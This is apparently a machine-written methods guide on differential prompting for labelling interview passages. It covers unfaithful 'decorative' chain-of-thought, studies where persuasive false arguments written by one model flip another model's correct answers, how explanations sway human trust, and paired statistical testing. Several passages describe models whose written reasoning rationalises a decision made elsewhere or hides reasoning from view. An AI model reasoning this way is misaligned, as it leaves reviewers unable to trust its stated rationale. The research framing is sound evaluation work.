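Written text can therefore determine the answer almost completely or hardly at all, depending on the model and the question. A low figure isn't necessarily a fault, because a model that ignores a false conclusion may be relying on the sound reasoning that preceded it. It may also be relying on an answer it had from the start, and this test doesn't distinguish between the two.

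The models also kept reasoning after the supplied text ended. On the science questions, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave a different answer about a third of the time when it had to answer immediately instead of explaining itself first. Models that answered immediately were usually more likely to match the conclusion of the supplied reasoning. This is another reason to keep the end of the prompt short, as the clinic template does.

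The early commitment that Cox and colleagues found in small models also appears when a model chooses an action. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could often detect a decision to call a software tool before the reasoning began. When they pushed the model's internal activity toward the opposite decision, the decision changed in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

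#### A decorative differential

The following answer to the clinic passage is an illustration of a differential that probably had no influence on the choice.

```
1. Candidates: transport, forgetting, cost
2. Evidence for
   transport: "The bus was late again". This clearly explains the
   missed visit.
   forgetting: The patient may have lost track of time.
   cost: Bus fares can be a burden.
3. Evidence against
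   transport: nothing
   forgetting: not mentioned
   cost: not mentioned
6. Final code: transport
```

The model omits "work conflict", the only serious rival, and instead lists two codes that no careful coder would defend, dismissing each in two words. The word "clearly" shows its choice before the comparison starts, and the model skips the steps that would have tested that choice. The final code is still right under the template's tie rule, so measuring accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

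A longer and more balanced answer could be just as decorative. To find out, a team can take finished answers, remove the final code, alter the arguments and have the model write only the code. Three alterations are useful:

- Delete all the arguments but keep the list of candidates.
- Reverse the order of the arguments without changing their wording.
- Change the deciding fact. In the template's sample answer, the edited text could state that the clinic would still have seen the patient, with the tie step removed. A model that follows the argument should then choose "work conflict".

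The team should also rerun unaltered copies, since some codes will change by chance. If deletion changes no more codes than these reruns do, the arguments were unnecessary for those passages. If reversing the order changes many codes, the model's choice depends on the position of the arguments as well as their content. An unchanged code after a fact is edited is harder to interpret, because the model may have correctly ignored a fact that the passage doesn't support.

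The alterations have to be thorough. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely matters, because models can recover the answer from the other steps. A team that deletes the argument for "transport" should also delete any later repetition of it. Paraphrasing is also risky. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), paraphrased reasoning led most models to write about 60% less and made their answers less robust. With a reasoning model, the team should turn off the built-in reasoning for this check if it can, or the model may reconstruct the deleted arguments where the team can't see them.

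### False arguments and right answers

A differential prompt, like BiasPrompting, has a model argue for labels that are mostly wrong, and one of these arguments may be too persuasive.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, measured how easily false arguments mislead Qwen3.5-27B. Ni used 300 four-option exam questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven screening tests, and added a note naming the wrong option the model was most likely to choose. Some notes also included a false argument, which Claude Opus 5.5 had written to be as persuasive as possible. The table shows how often the model then answered wrongly.

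| Added text | Placed before the question | Placed after the options |
|---|---|---|
| Note naming a wrong option | 14% | 22% |
| Note with a false argument | 67% | 40% |

Without any note, the error rate was 0.9%. In a differential answer, the arguments come after the passage and the codes, so 40% is the more relevant of the two figures for false arguments. That figure averages over different kinds of notes. The error rate was 21% when the note came from "another participant" and was worded tentatively, and 82% when it came from the session organizer and was worded confidently. A model's own argument for a candidate has no outside authority behind it, so 21% is a better guide, though still a rough one.

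Other models may be much harder to mislead. Ni cites tests by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" changed 45% of this model's correct answers but less than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Ni also tested 100 questions that the model got right only some of the time. After a false argument, the model abandoned 40% of its correct answers, compared with 21% when its own earlier reasoning and answer appeared in the conversation before the argument. Including the earlier reasoning also made the model keep more of its wrong answers. A note that only named the right option corrected 80% of them without the earlier reasoning and 23% with it.

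This suggests that having the model write a reasoned first answer before the alternatives, as physicians do in deliberate reflection, would probably lead to fewer harms but also fewer rescues. Nobody seems to have tested this with a differential prompt.

#### Judging two arguments side by side

Ni's experiment paired the false argument with a competing one only when the model's earlier answer was also present. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, came closer to a differential by comparing two situations, using exam and reasoning questions on which models disagreed. In one, a model gave its answer and a user replied with another model's answer and reasoning. In the other, the model saw both answers side by side and judged which was more accurate. Whenever the first answer was wrong, the competing one was right. The table gives averages for eight models.

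| How the model met the competing answer | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| User's reply, answer only | 16% | 32% |
| User's reply, about half the reasoning | 34% | 52% |
| User's reply, full reasoning | 45% | 66% |
| Side by side, full reasoning | 31% | 56% |

More reasoning made the models more likely to switch, whether or not it was correct. But they also responded to its quality. In a sample of the full replies, another model rated the competing reasoning higher than the original on average when the first model switched, and lower when it didn't.

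Seven of the eight models abandoned fewer right answers when comparing the answers side by side than in the conversation. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share of right answers abandoned fell from 80% to 43%. A differential prompt is more like the side-by-side comparison, because no user is pressing the model to change its answer.

Even so, the side-by-side rates would reduce accuracy on an easy task. By the formula for rescues and harms, a rescue rate of 56% and a harm rate of 31% break even when 64% of the first answers are right, and accuracy falls if more are right. The break-even point is probably higher for a typical set of passages, because Kim and Khashabi chose questions on which models disagreed, and a model should reject a wrong alternative more easily when the passage is clear.

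#### Arguments from others and arguments of its own

Neither experiment tested a model on arguments it had written itself for several candidates, so the results only partly apply to a differential prompt. Some evidence suggests that who wrote an argument matters little. In Ni's experiment, a correct worked solution protected the answer about equally well whether it appeared as the model's own or another participant's, though the data can't rule out a difference of five points. Xiong and colleagues found that inserted steps had similar effects in a model's own reasoning and in another model's. Changed conclusions had less consistent effects. On the science questions, one model followed them 59% of the time in its own reasoning and 46% of the time in reasoning from other models.

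Ni's false arguments may differ from those a differential prompt produces more in quality than in authorship. A stronger model wrote Ni's under instructions to persuade, whereas a differential prompt should ask for exact quotations and objections. But a model may have difficulty rejecting an argument that rests on its own mistaken belief. Ni's results show that false arguments from another model can displace a right answer, but not how often a model's own arguments do so.

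### Whether readers trust wrong answers more

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested a differential format on physicians. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups, and every radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked without AI. The other three each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

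Step-by-step reasoning raised the radiologists' accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI. The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the differential by 2.5, but either smaller gain could be due to chance. The three formats differed mainly when GPT-4's leading diagnosis was wrong.

| Format | Cases with a wrong leading diagnosis | Radiologists who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 5 of 20 | 25–31% |
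| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 of 20 | 30% |
| Differential | 7 of 20 | 63–80% |

The ranges separate cases with correct explanations from those with incorrect ones. In three of the seven differential cases, many radiologists followed the first entry on the list even though the correct diagnosis was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages physicians from thinking of anything else. The incomplete checklist that Kämmer and colleagues gave to students may have had a similar effect.

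These percentages come from a few cases, and the formats gave wrong answers for different patients, some of whom may have been harder to diagnose. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, radiologists with the differential did about as well as those with step-by-step reasoning (96% and 94%). The differential still did worse in a separate analysis that included all the cases and adjusted for whether the output was correct. The format also lacked evidence against each diagnosis, so the experiment is a reason for caution about ranked lists but doesn't test the full differential answer.

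#### Showing readers the case against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did show readers objections. They asked high school graduates to judge whether an AI's answers to hard science and mathematics problems were correct. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 saw a different kind of explanation. The percentages below of wrong answers accepted are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

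| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Readers who saw arguments both for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but readers who saw the full reasoning judged correctly just as often. With about 200 judgments per group, the 6.6-point gain over no explanation could be due to chance. The arguments also concerned a single answer, whereas a differential covers several.

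Two earlier experiments gave people evidence for and against each possibility without a recommendation. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions this way than with a recommendation and relied less on the AI, but also rejected good advice slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, but it showed the evidence only on request, and people made little use of it. A team that hides the arguments behind a button may get the same result.

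#### When explanations help

One-sided explanations often make people agree with a model more without making them better at telling when it is wrong. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and accuracy didn't clearly improve. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a small overall benefit from explanations, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with them (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

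The effect of explanations depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from a law school admission test along with an AI's answers, 60% of which were right. When the AI was wrong, people who saw only its answer answered correctly 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for people who also saw its explanation. Explanations also raised agreement with the AI's right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. On visual puzzles, they raised people's confidence but not their accuracy.

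A likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the text of a logic question but can't easily check a verbal description of a visual pattern. Coding interview passages should be closer to the logic questions, because a coder can compare each quotation and objection with the passage, but this helps only if the coder makes the comparison. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), readers' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, and they tended to accept reasoning with missing steps. Coders could likewise accept a one-line dismissal of a serious rival label.

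### What a reviewer can learn from a rationale

Rationales can also help a reviewer find errors, and the best evidence comes from a study of a differential prompt. Savage and colleagues had two physicians check the first 100 rationales that GPT-4 wrote with the differential version of their prompt. The physicians looked for factual mistakes and false logic without seeing the exam question, the correct answer or the grade. They found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers.

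How useful this is depends on how many answers are wrong to begin with. If w is the share of wrong answers, the chance that an answer with a flawed rationale is wrong is

0.65w / (0.65w + 0.18(1 − w))

The table applies these rates to 1,000 answers.

| | 10% of answers wrong | 25% of answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with a flawed rationale | 65 | 163 |
| Right answers with a flawed rationale | 162 | 135 |
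| Chance that an answer with a flawed rationale is wrong | 29% | 55% |
| Wrong answers without a visible flaw | 35 | 87 |
| Chance that an answer without a visible flaw is wrong | 4.5% | 12.5% |

When 10% of the answers are wrong, the reviewer follows up 227 flawed rationales and finds 65 errors, compared with about 23 in a random sample of the same size. Most of the flagged answers are still right, so the reviewer should recheck them rather than reject them outright. When 25% are wrong, more than half of the flagged answers are errors, but the error rate among the answers that pass is still higher than the 10% for the whole set in the first case.

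The 65% figure is also imprecise. GPT-4 got about 22% of the exam questions wrong with this prompt, so the figure probably comes from about 15 flawed rationales among 22 or so wrong answers. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 80%. Across that range, if 10% of answers were wrong, a flagged answer would have a 22 to 33% chance of being wrong.

The reviewer has to read all 1,000 rationales to find the flawed ones. That may be faster than reading 1,000 long patient records, but it saves little time when each item is a two-sentence interview passage that an experienced coder could label in the time it takes to read the model's arguments.

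The physicians in this review were looking for mistakes, while the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues were trying to reach a diagnosis. That difference may explain why the physicians caught errors in the written reasoning and the radiologists picked up errors from the list of diagnoses. A team could give its reviewers the physicians' task by hiding the model's final code until they have marked each quotation and objection as sound or unsound and chosen a code themselves.

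## Testing whether the prompt helps on a given task

A team can't tell from published results whether a differential prompt will improve its own labels, because the effect depends on the model, the codebook and how often the current prompt is already right. It can test this in seven steps: label a sample, write the competing prompts, run them all on the same items, count the labels that change from wrong to right and from right to wrong, inspect the confusion matrix, compare costs, and decide which prompt to use.

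### Fix the sample

The team draws a random sample of passages from the interviews it wants to code, and people code them without seeing any model's answers, which could sway them. The team then splits the sample into a development set and a test set. It can read the errors on the development set and reword the prompts as often as it likes. It runs only the final prompts on the test set, because a prompt tuned on 200 passages will usually score higher on those passages than on new ones.

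All passages from one interview should go into the same part, since they share a speaker and often a story. For the same reason, 500 passages from 50 interviews contain less information than 500 from 500 interviews. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the nine gaps between neighboring models in the top ten of a leaderboard. Four gaps were too small for the benchmark to detect reliably when all questions were treated as independent, and six were too small when questions were grouped by subject.

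### Write the competing prompts

If the differential prompt beats a direct answer, the gain may come from listing alternatives, from the extra reasoning, or from the extra computation. Comparing it with the other prompts in the table separates these explanations. Every prompt asks the model to end with one code.

| Prompt | What the model does before the code | What a comparison with the full differential prompt measures |
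|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Nothing | The total effect of switching |
| Plain chain-of-thought | Thinks step by step | What the differential format adds to ordinary reasoning |
| Equal-length reasoning | Explains what happened to the patient, at the length of a differential answer, without naming rival codes | The effect of alternatives apart from length |
| List without arguments | Names up to three candidates | The effect of the arguments |
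| Vote at equal cost | Reasons step by step in several runs, as in self-consistency | Whether repetition is a better use of the same money |

All the prompts need the same definitions, tie rule and "none fits" option. If only the differential prompt contains the tie rule, the team may credit the list of alternatives with an improvement that came from the rule.

The equal-length prompt is an imperfect control. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) points out that an instruction to write more changes the content of a model's answer as well as its length. The team should at least check that the two prompts produce answers of similar length.

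The vote can be a strong baseline. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that repeated sampling outperformed two methods in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers, when all used the same number of tokens. But *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) found that voting can lower accuracy in small models, and *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) argues that extra runs add little once a model is nearly always right the first time.

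The direct-answer prompt deserves careful writing too. *Sample More, Reflect Less* reports that when *ReasonLab* (2026) compared eight prompting techniques on multiple-choice questions, the plain prompt matched or beat the more elaborate ones in most configurations. A team that only wants to know whether to switch can start by comparing its current prompt, the vote and the full differential prompt. It needs the other comparisons to find out why one prompt did better.

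### Check that the direct answer is direct

A model may reason in writing even when the prompt asks for only the answer. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) measured how much this distorts comparisons and found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had done nothing to prevent such reasoning.

They got direct answers in two ways. For the requested baseline, they told the model to give only its final answer, but one model still began its reply to a division problem by explaining that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. For the forced baseline, they started the model's reply with the opening words of the answer and stopped it after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room for an explanation. In the clinic task, the reply could start with "Final code:" and end a few tokens later.

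The researchers ran 29 open models with any built-in reasoning mode switched off. On average, 43% of the requested answers to math questions and 32% of those on a set of logic and language tasks were longer than 16 tokens. On grade-school math, the share of long answers ranged from 0 to 100% across models. A language model checked a sample of the answers and found a reasoning step in about two thirds of the long math answers and in at most 1% of the short ones.

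The most accurate model they tested was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from Alibaba, also with reasoning off. The table shows how many points it gained from chain-of-thought.

| Questions | Long requested answers | Gain over requested baseline | Gain over forced baseline | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 79% | 2.7 | 16.0 | 3.4 |
| Grade-school math | 76% | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
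| Logic and language | 39% | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
| Trivia across several passages | 1% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

On competition math, the same model could appear to gain almost nothing or a great deal from the same chain-of-thought prompt. The responses requested as a baseline already contained most of the reasoning whose effect the comparison was meant to measure.

The corrected gain estimates the first of these figures from the second. If w is the share of long requested answers, C the accuracy with chain-of-thought and F the accuracy with forced answers, then

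gain over requested baseline ≈ (1 − w) × (C − F)

For competition math, this is 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points. The formula assumes that long answers are as accurate as chain-of-thought answers and short ones as accurate as forced answers. Across the 29 models, the formula worked well on competition math and less well on grade-school math. It didn't help on the trivia questions, which the researchers had held back to test their findings, because those answers are often long names, so length doesn't indicate reasoning.

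The choice of baseline also changed which models seemed to benefit. In about one in five pairs of models, the model that gained more under one baseline gained less under the other. Five example questions with bare answers lowered accuracy on grade-school math by 5.7 points under the requested baseline but raised it by 2.9 points under the forced one. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted, as long answers fell from 44% to 4%. A team that adds coded examples to its direct prompt could cause the same shift without noticing.

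Small changes in the request also affect answer length. When the researchers forbade any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers to grade-school math were still long, compared with all of them when the request didn't mention working. Accuracy under the forced baseline stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% for every request they used.

#### Which baseline to use

The right baseline depends on what the team is deciding. A team whose current prompt asks only for the code should compare the differential prompt with that prompt, including any reasoning the model adds. A team that wants to know whether written reasoning helps at all needs the forced baseline. For a team that doesn't know which baseline it will use, Ariel and colleagues recommend splitting the pilot between the two. When they used small pilots to choose which models should get chain-of-thought, the split reduced the worst-case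 loss on all four sets of questions.

Forcing an answer can do more than remove reasoning. One model in their panel rarely reasoned when asked for the answer alone, yet it scored 50.7% on competition math when they wrote the start of its reply and 36.2% when they didn't. In other models, forcing lowers accuracy. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote the start of four models' replies and scored the first answer each gave. Compared with switching off the reasoning mode, average accuracy fell by 9 points on yes-or-no questions, 18 on multiple-choice questions and 51 on open ones.

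A model is probably less likely to reason unasked on a codebook task than on math. Lei and colleagues tested six models with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. The models still reasoned explicitly in 5% of answers to yes-or-no questions, 46% of multiple-choice answers and nearly all open answers. A stricter instruction to answer without reasoning reduced the multiple-choice figure to 5%. Choosing from five codes is closest to multiple choice, so a strict instruction may be enough to prevent most unrequested reasoning. The team can check by counting how many direct answers contain more than a code.

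#### Models that always reason

For some leading models, neither baseline removes the reasoning. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists models on which users can't turn reasoning off, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's recent models also reject replies that the user has begun, so a forced baseline is impossible. OpenAI's page *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max" for that model, with no option to turn reasoning off.

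Some models reason in hidden text before they reply, so even a short "direct answer" may follow long reasoning. With these models, the test can still show what the differential instruction adds to the model's own reasoning, but not how the model would do without hidden reasoning. A small gain may mean that the model already compares the labels before it replies.

The team should use the same reasoning setting for every prompt, and ideally repeat the test at a lower and a higher setting. It should also record the billed tokens, because the differential prompt may change how much hidden reasoning the model does. Anthropic warns that some models may refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the reply. A differential prompt asks for arguments about the passage, which shouldn't normally trigger a refusal, but the team should count any refusals as errors.

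### Run every prompt on the same passages

A test that uses only one wording of each prompt can mislead, because accuracy can depend on the wording. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested ten models of 3 to 13 billion parameters with ten wordings of each kind of prompt. Minimal prompts contained little or no description of the task, and instruction prompts stated the task and the possible labels. On multiple-choice datasets, accuracy varied by 20 to 30% across minimal wordings and by only 2 to 3% across instruction wordings.

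On AG News, every model did worse with clear instructions than with minimal prompts under one way of reading off the label. Adding two labeled examples per class helped most consistently. The models were small, and half of them had no training in following instructions, so larger models may vary less.

Even a spread of 2 to 3% between wordings is as large as the gain a team might hope for from a differential prompt, so the team could write three wordings of each prompt and compare the averages. If the differential prompt does better with one wording and worse with two, the wording probably matters more than listing alternatives.

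The same prompt can also give different answers on different runs. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 doesn't fully prevent this. When Ariel and colleagues sent 20 requests to Qwen4-Max twice at temperature 0, three of the requests got a long answer one time and a short answer the other. Anthropic no longer lets users change the temperature on its recent models.

Running the current prompt twice and comparing the results shows how much they vary by chance. If 6% of the passages switch between right and wrong between the two runs, and a new prompt changes 10%, chance may account for more than half of the new prompt's changes. Averaging several runs per passage reduces this noise, but three runs of 500 passages still count as 500 passages, because repeating the runs doesn't make the passages more varied.

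### Count the changes and test them

Two prompts with accuracies of 76 and 79% may differ on 15 passages or on 150. McNemar's test uses only the passages that one prompt gets right and the other gets wrong. If the prompts are equally good, each of these is as likely to be a rescue as a harm, like the flip of a fair coin. With b rescues and c harms, the usual version of the test computes

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

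A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The table shows two invented outcomes for 500 clinic passages. In both, accuracy rises from 76% to 79%.

| | Many changes | Few changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompts right | 355 | 375 |
| Rescues | 40 | 20 |
| Harms | 25 | 5 |
| Both prompts wrong | 80 | 100 |
| χ² | 196/65 = 3.02 | 196/25 = 7.84 |
| p-value | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 95% interval for the gain, in points | −0.1 to 6.1 | 1.1 to 4.9 |

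The team has good evidence of an improvement only in the right-hand column. The unpaired z-test that Vu and colleagues used for BiasPrompting would give a p-value of about 0.26 in both columns, so it would not detect the improvement.

With few changes, the coin-flip probabilities can be calculated exactly. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version for fewer than 25 changes and the formula above for 25 or more. The versions can disagree near the significance threshold. Kotawala gives an example with 10,042 questions where a simpler formula gives a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gives 0.054, a difference too small to base a decision on.

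If the team has averaged several runs or wordings, each passage has a score between 0 and 1, so McNemar's test no longer applies. The team can instead use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the existing one and recalculates the gain each time. Drawing whole interviews instead of single passages also accounts for the similarity between passages from the same interview.

The more comparisons a team runs, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by chance. The Holm procedure, which *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses, corrects for this. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/5, or 0.01, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one misses its threshold. A team can avoid the correction for its most important comparison by naming that comparison in advance.

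#### How many passages

The necessary sample depends on the gain the team wants to detect and on how many passages change between right and wrong. If d is the share that changes and g is the net gain, the approximate number is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / g² ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and 0.84 to 80% power, so the test would detect a real gain of this size four times in five. For a gain of 3 points when 10% of answers change, n is 7.85 × 0.10/0.03², or about 870. Roughly 57 of those would be rescues and 30 would be harms.

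| Net gain to detect | 10% of answers change | 20% change | 30% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,930 | 5,890 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 | 2,620 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |

The development part provides an estimate of d. Small samples can detect only large effects. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes two methods that differed on 35 of 200 questions, 18 in one direction and 17 in the other. A test of that size can reliably detect only differences of at least 8.3 points, so the near-tie doesn't show that the methods are equally good. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compares three prompts for sorting documents. A sample of 1,001 documents measured differences between the prompts to within about 1.2 to 2.4 points, and a sample of 38,377 to within 0.35.

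Ready-made sample-size calculators can give the wrong number because many are designed for testing the two prompts on separate samples. On 40 leaderboard comparisons, Kotawala found that the formula for separate samples typically gave about twice as many questions as a paired test needs. A common shortcut for converting that formula's result gives too few. In one example, it gave 515 questions when the correct number was 1,028.

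### Look at each label separately

The new prompt can improve results overall but worsen them on the code that matters most to the study, so the team should compare the confusion matrices for the old and new prompts.

A random sample contains too few passages to test the prompt on a rare code. If "distrust" applies to 2% of passages, a sample of 870 contains about 17 of them. Even five rescues and no harms among those 17 would give an exact p-value of 0.06. The team can search the remaining interviews for words such as "trust" or "afraid" and have people code the matching passages. These extra passages show how often the prompted model finds the code, at least when the speaker uses such words, but they don't belong in the overall accuracy. The random sample is still needed to count how often the prompted model assigns "distrust" wrongly.

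A blind review of some changed labels can show whether apparent harms are really mistakes in the reference labels.

### Compare the costs and decide

A differential answer may be 400 tokens longer than a direct one. The token counts in TextReasoningBench show that the difference can be much larger for methods that search through many branches. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, so 400 extra tokens cost two cents. For the 500 passages in the McNemar example, that is $10 for a net gain of 15 correct codes, or about 67 cents each. Hidden reasoning can change this figure considerably, because Anthropic, for example, bills for all of it even when the user never sees it.

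The team should decide before the test what minimum gain would justify the cost. If the whole interval for the gain is above that minimum, the team can switch prompts. If the interval includes zero, the cheaper prompt is the sensible default, and a larger new sample may show whether the other prompt helps. Adding passages in small batches and stopping at the first significant result would make a false positive much more likely.

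The choice also depends on what else the money could buy. If the team can tell which passages are doubtful, and a person can check one for 50 cents and usually get it right, the team may do better to spend the $10 on 20 checks.

### Use the prompt only where cheap runs disagree

The team can run two direct prompts on each passage, accept the code when they agree, and use the differential prompt only when they disagree. Easy passages then take little compute, and the differential prompt has fewer chances to change a correct code to a wrong one.

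*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested a similar rule on reasoning problems. Two inexpensive models answered each problem, and a panel of four took over when they disagreed. This was as accurate as using all four models every time, and its average cost was close to that of using two. On the harder benchmarks, it was also more accurate than a vote among repeated answers from one model at the same cost, because repeated answers share the same mistakes. The cheap runs should therefore come from two different models if possible. However, two models are more likely to agree on a wrong answer when they choose from only five codes than when they answer an open question.

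Suppose there are 10,000 passages, a cheap run costs 0.2 cents and a differential run costs 3 cents. The cheap runs agree on 8,500 passages and are right on 7,820 of those. On the other 1,500, the first cheap run is right on 675 and the differential prompt is right on 900. Where the cheap runs agree, the differential prompt would correct 68 wrong labels and replace 117 right labels with wrong ones.

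| Method | Cost | Correct codes |
|---|---|---|
| One cheap run for every passage | $20 | 8,495 |
| Two cheap runs, then the differential prompt for disagreements | $85 | 8,720 |
| Differential prompt for every passage | $300 | 8,671 |

In this example, routing costs less than a third as much as using the differential prompt on every passage and gets slightly more codes right. If the differential prompt corrected more codes than it made wrong on the easy passages, using it on every passage would be more accurate, and the team would have to decide whether the gain was worth $215.

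The team can test the routing rule without running the differential prompt again, because it already has that prompt's answer for every test passage. It needs only the two cheap answers for each passage to work out which code the rule would have chosen. It should also have a person check some passages where the cheap runs agree, because the rule never sends those to the differential prompt. In the example, these passages account for 680 of the 1,280 errors that remain.
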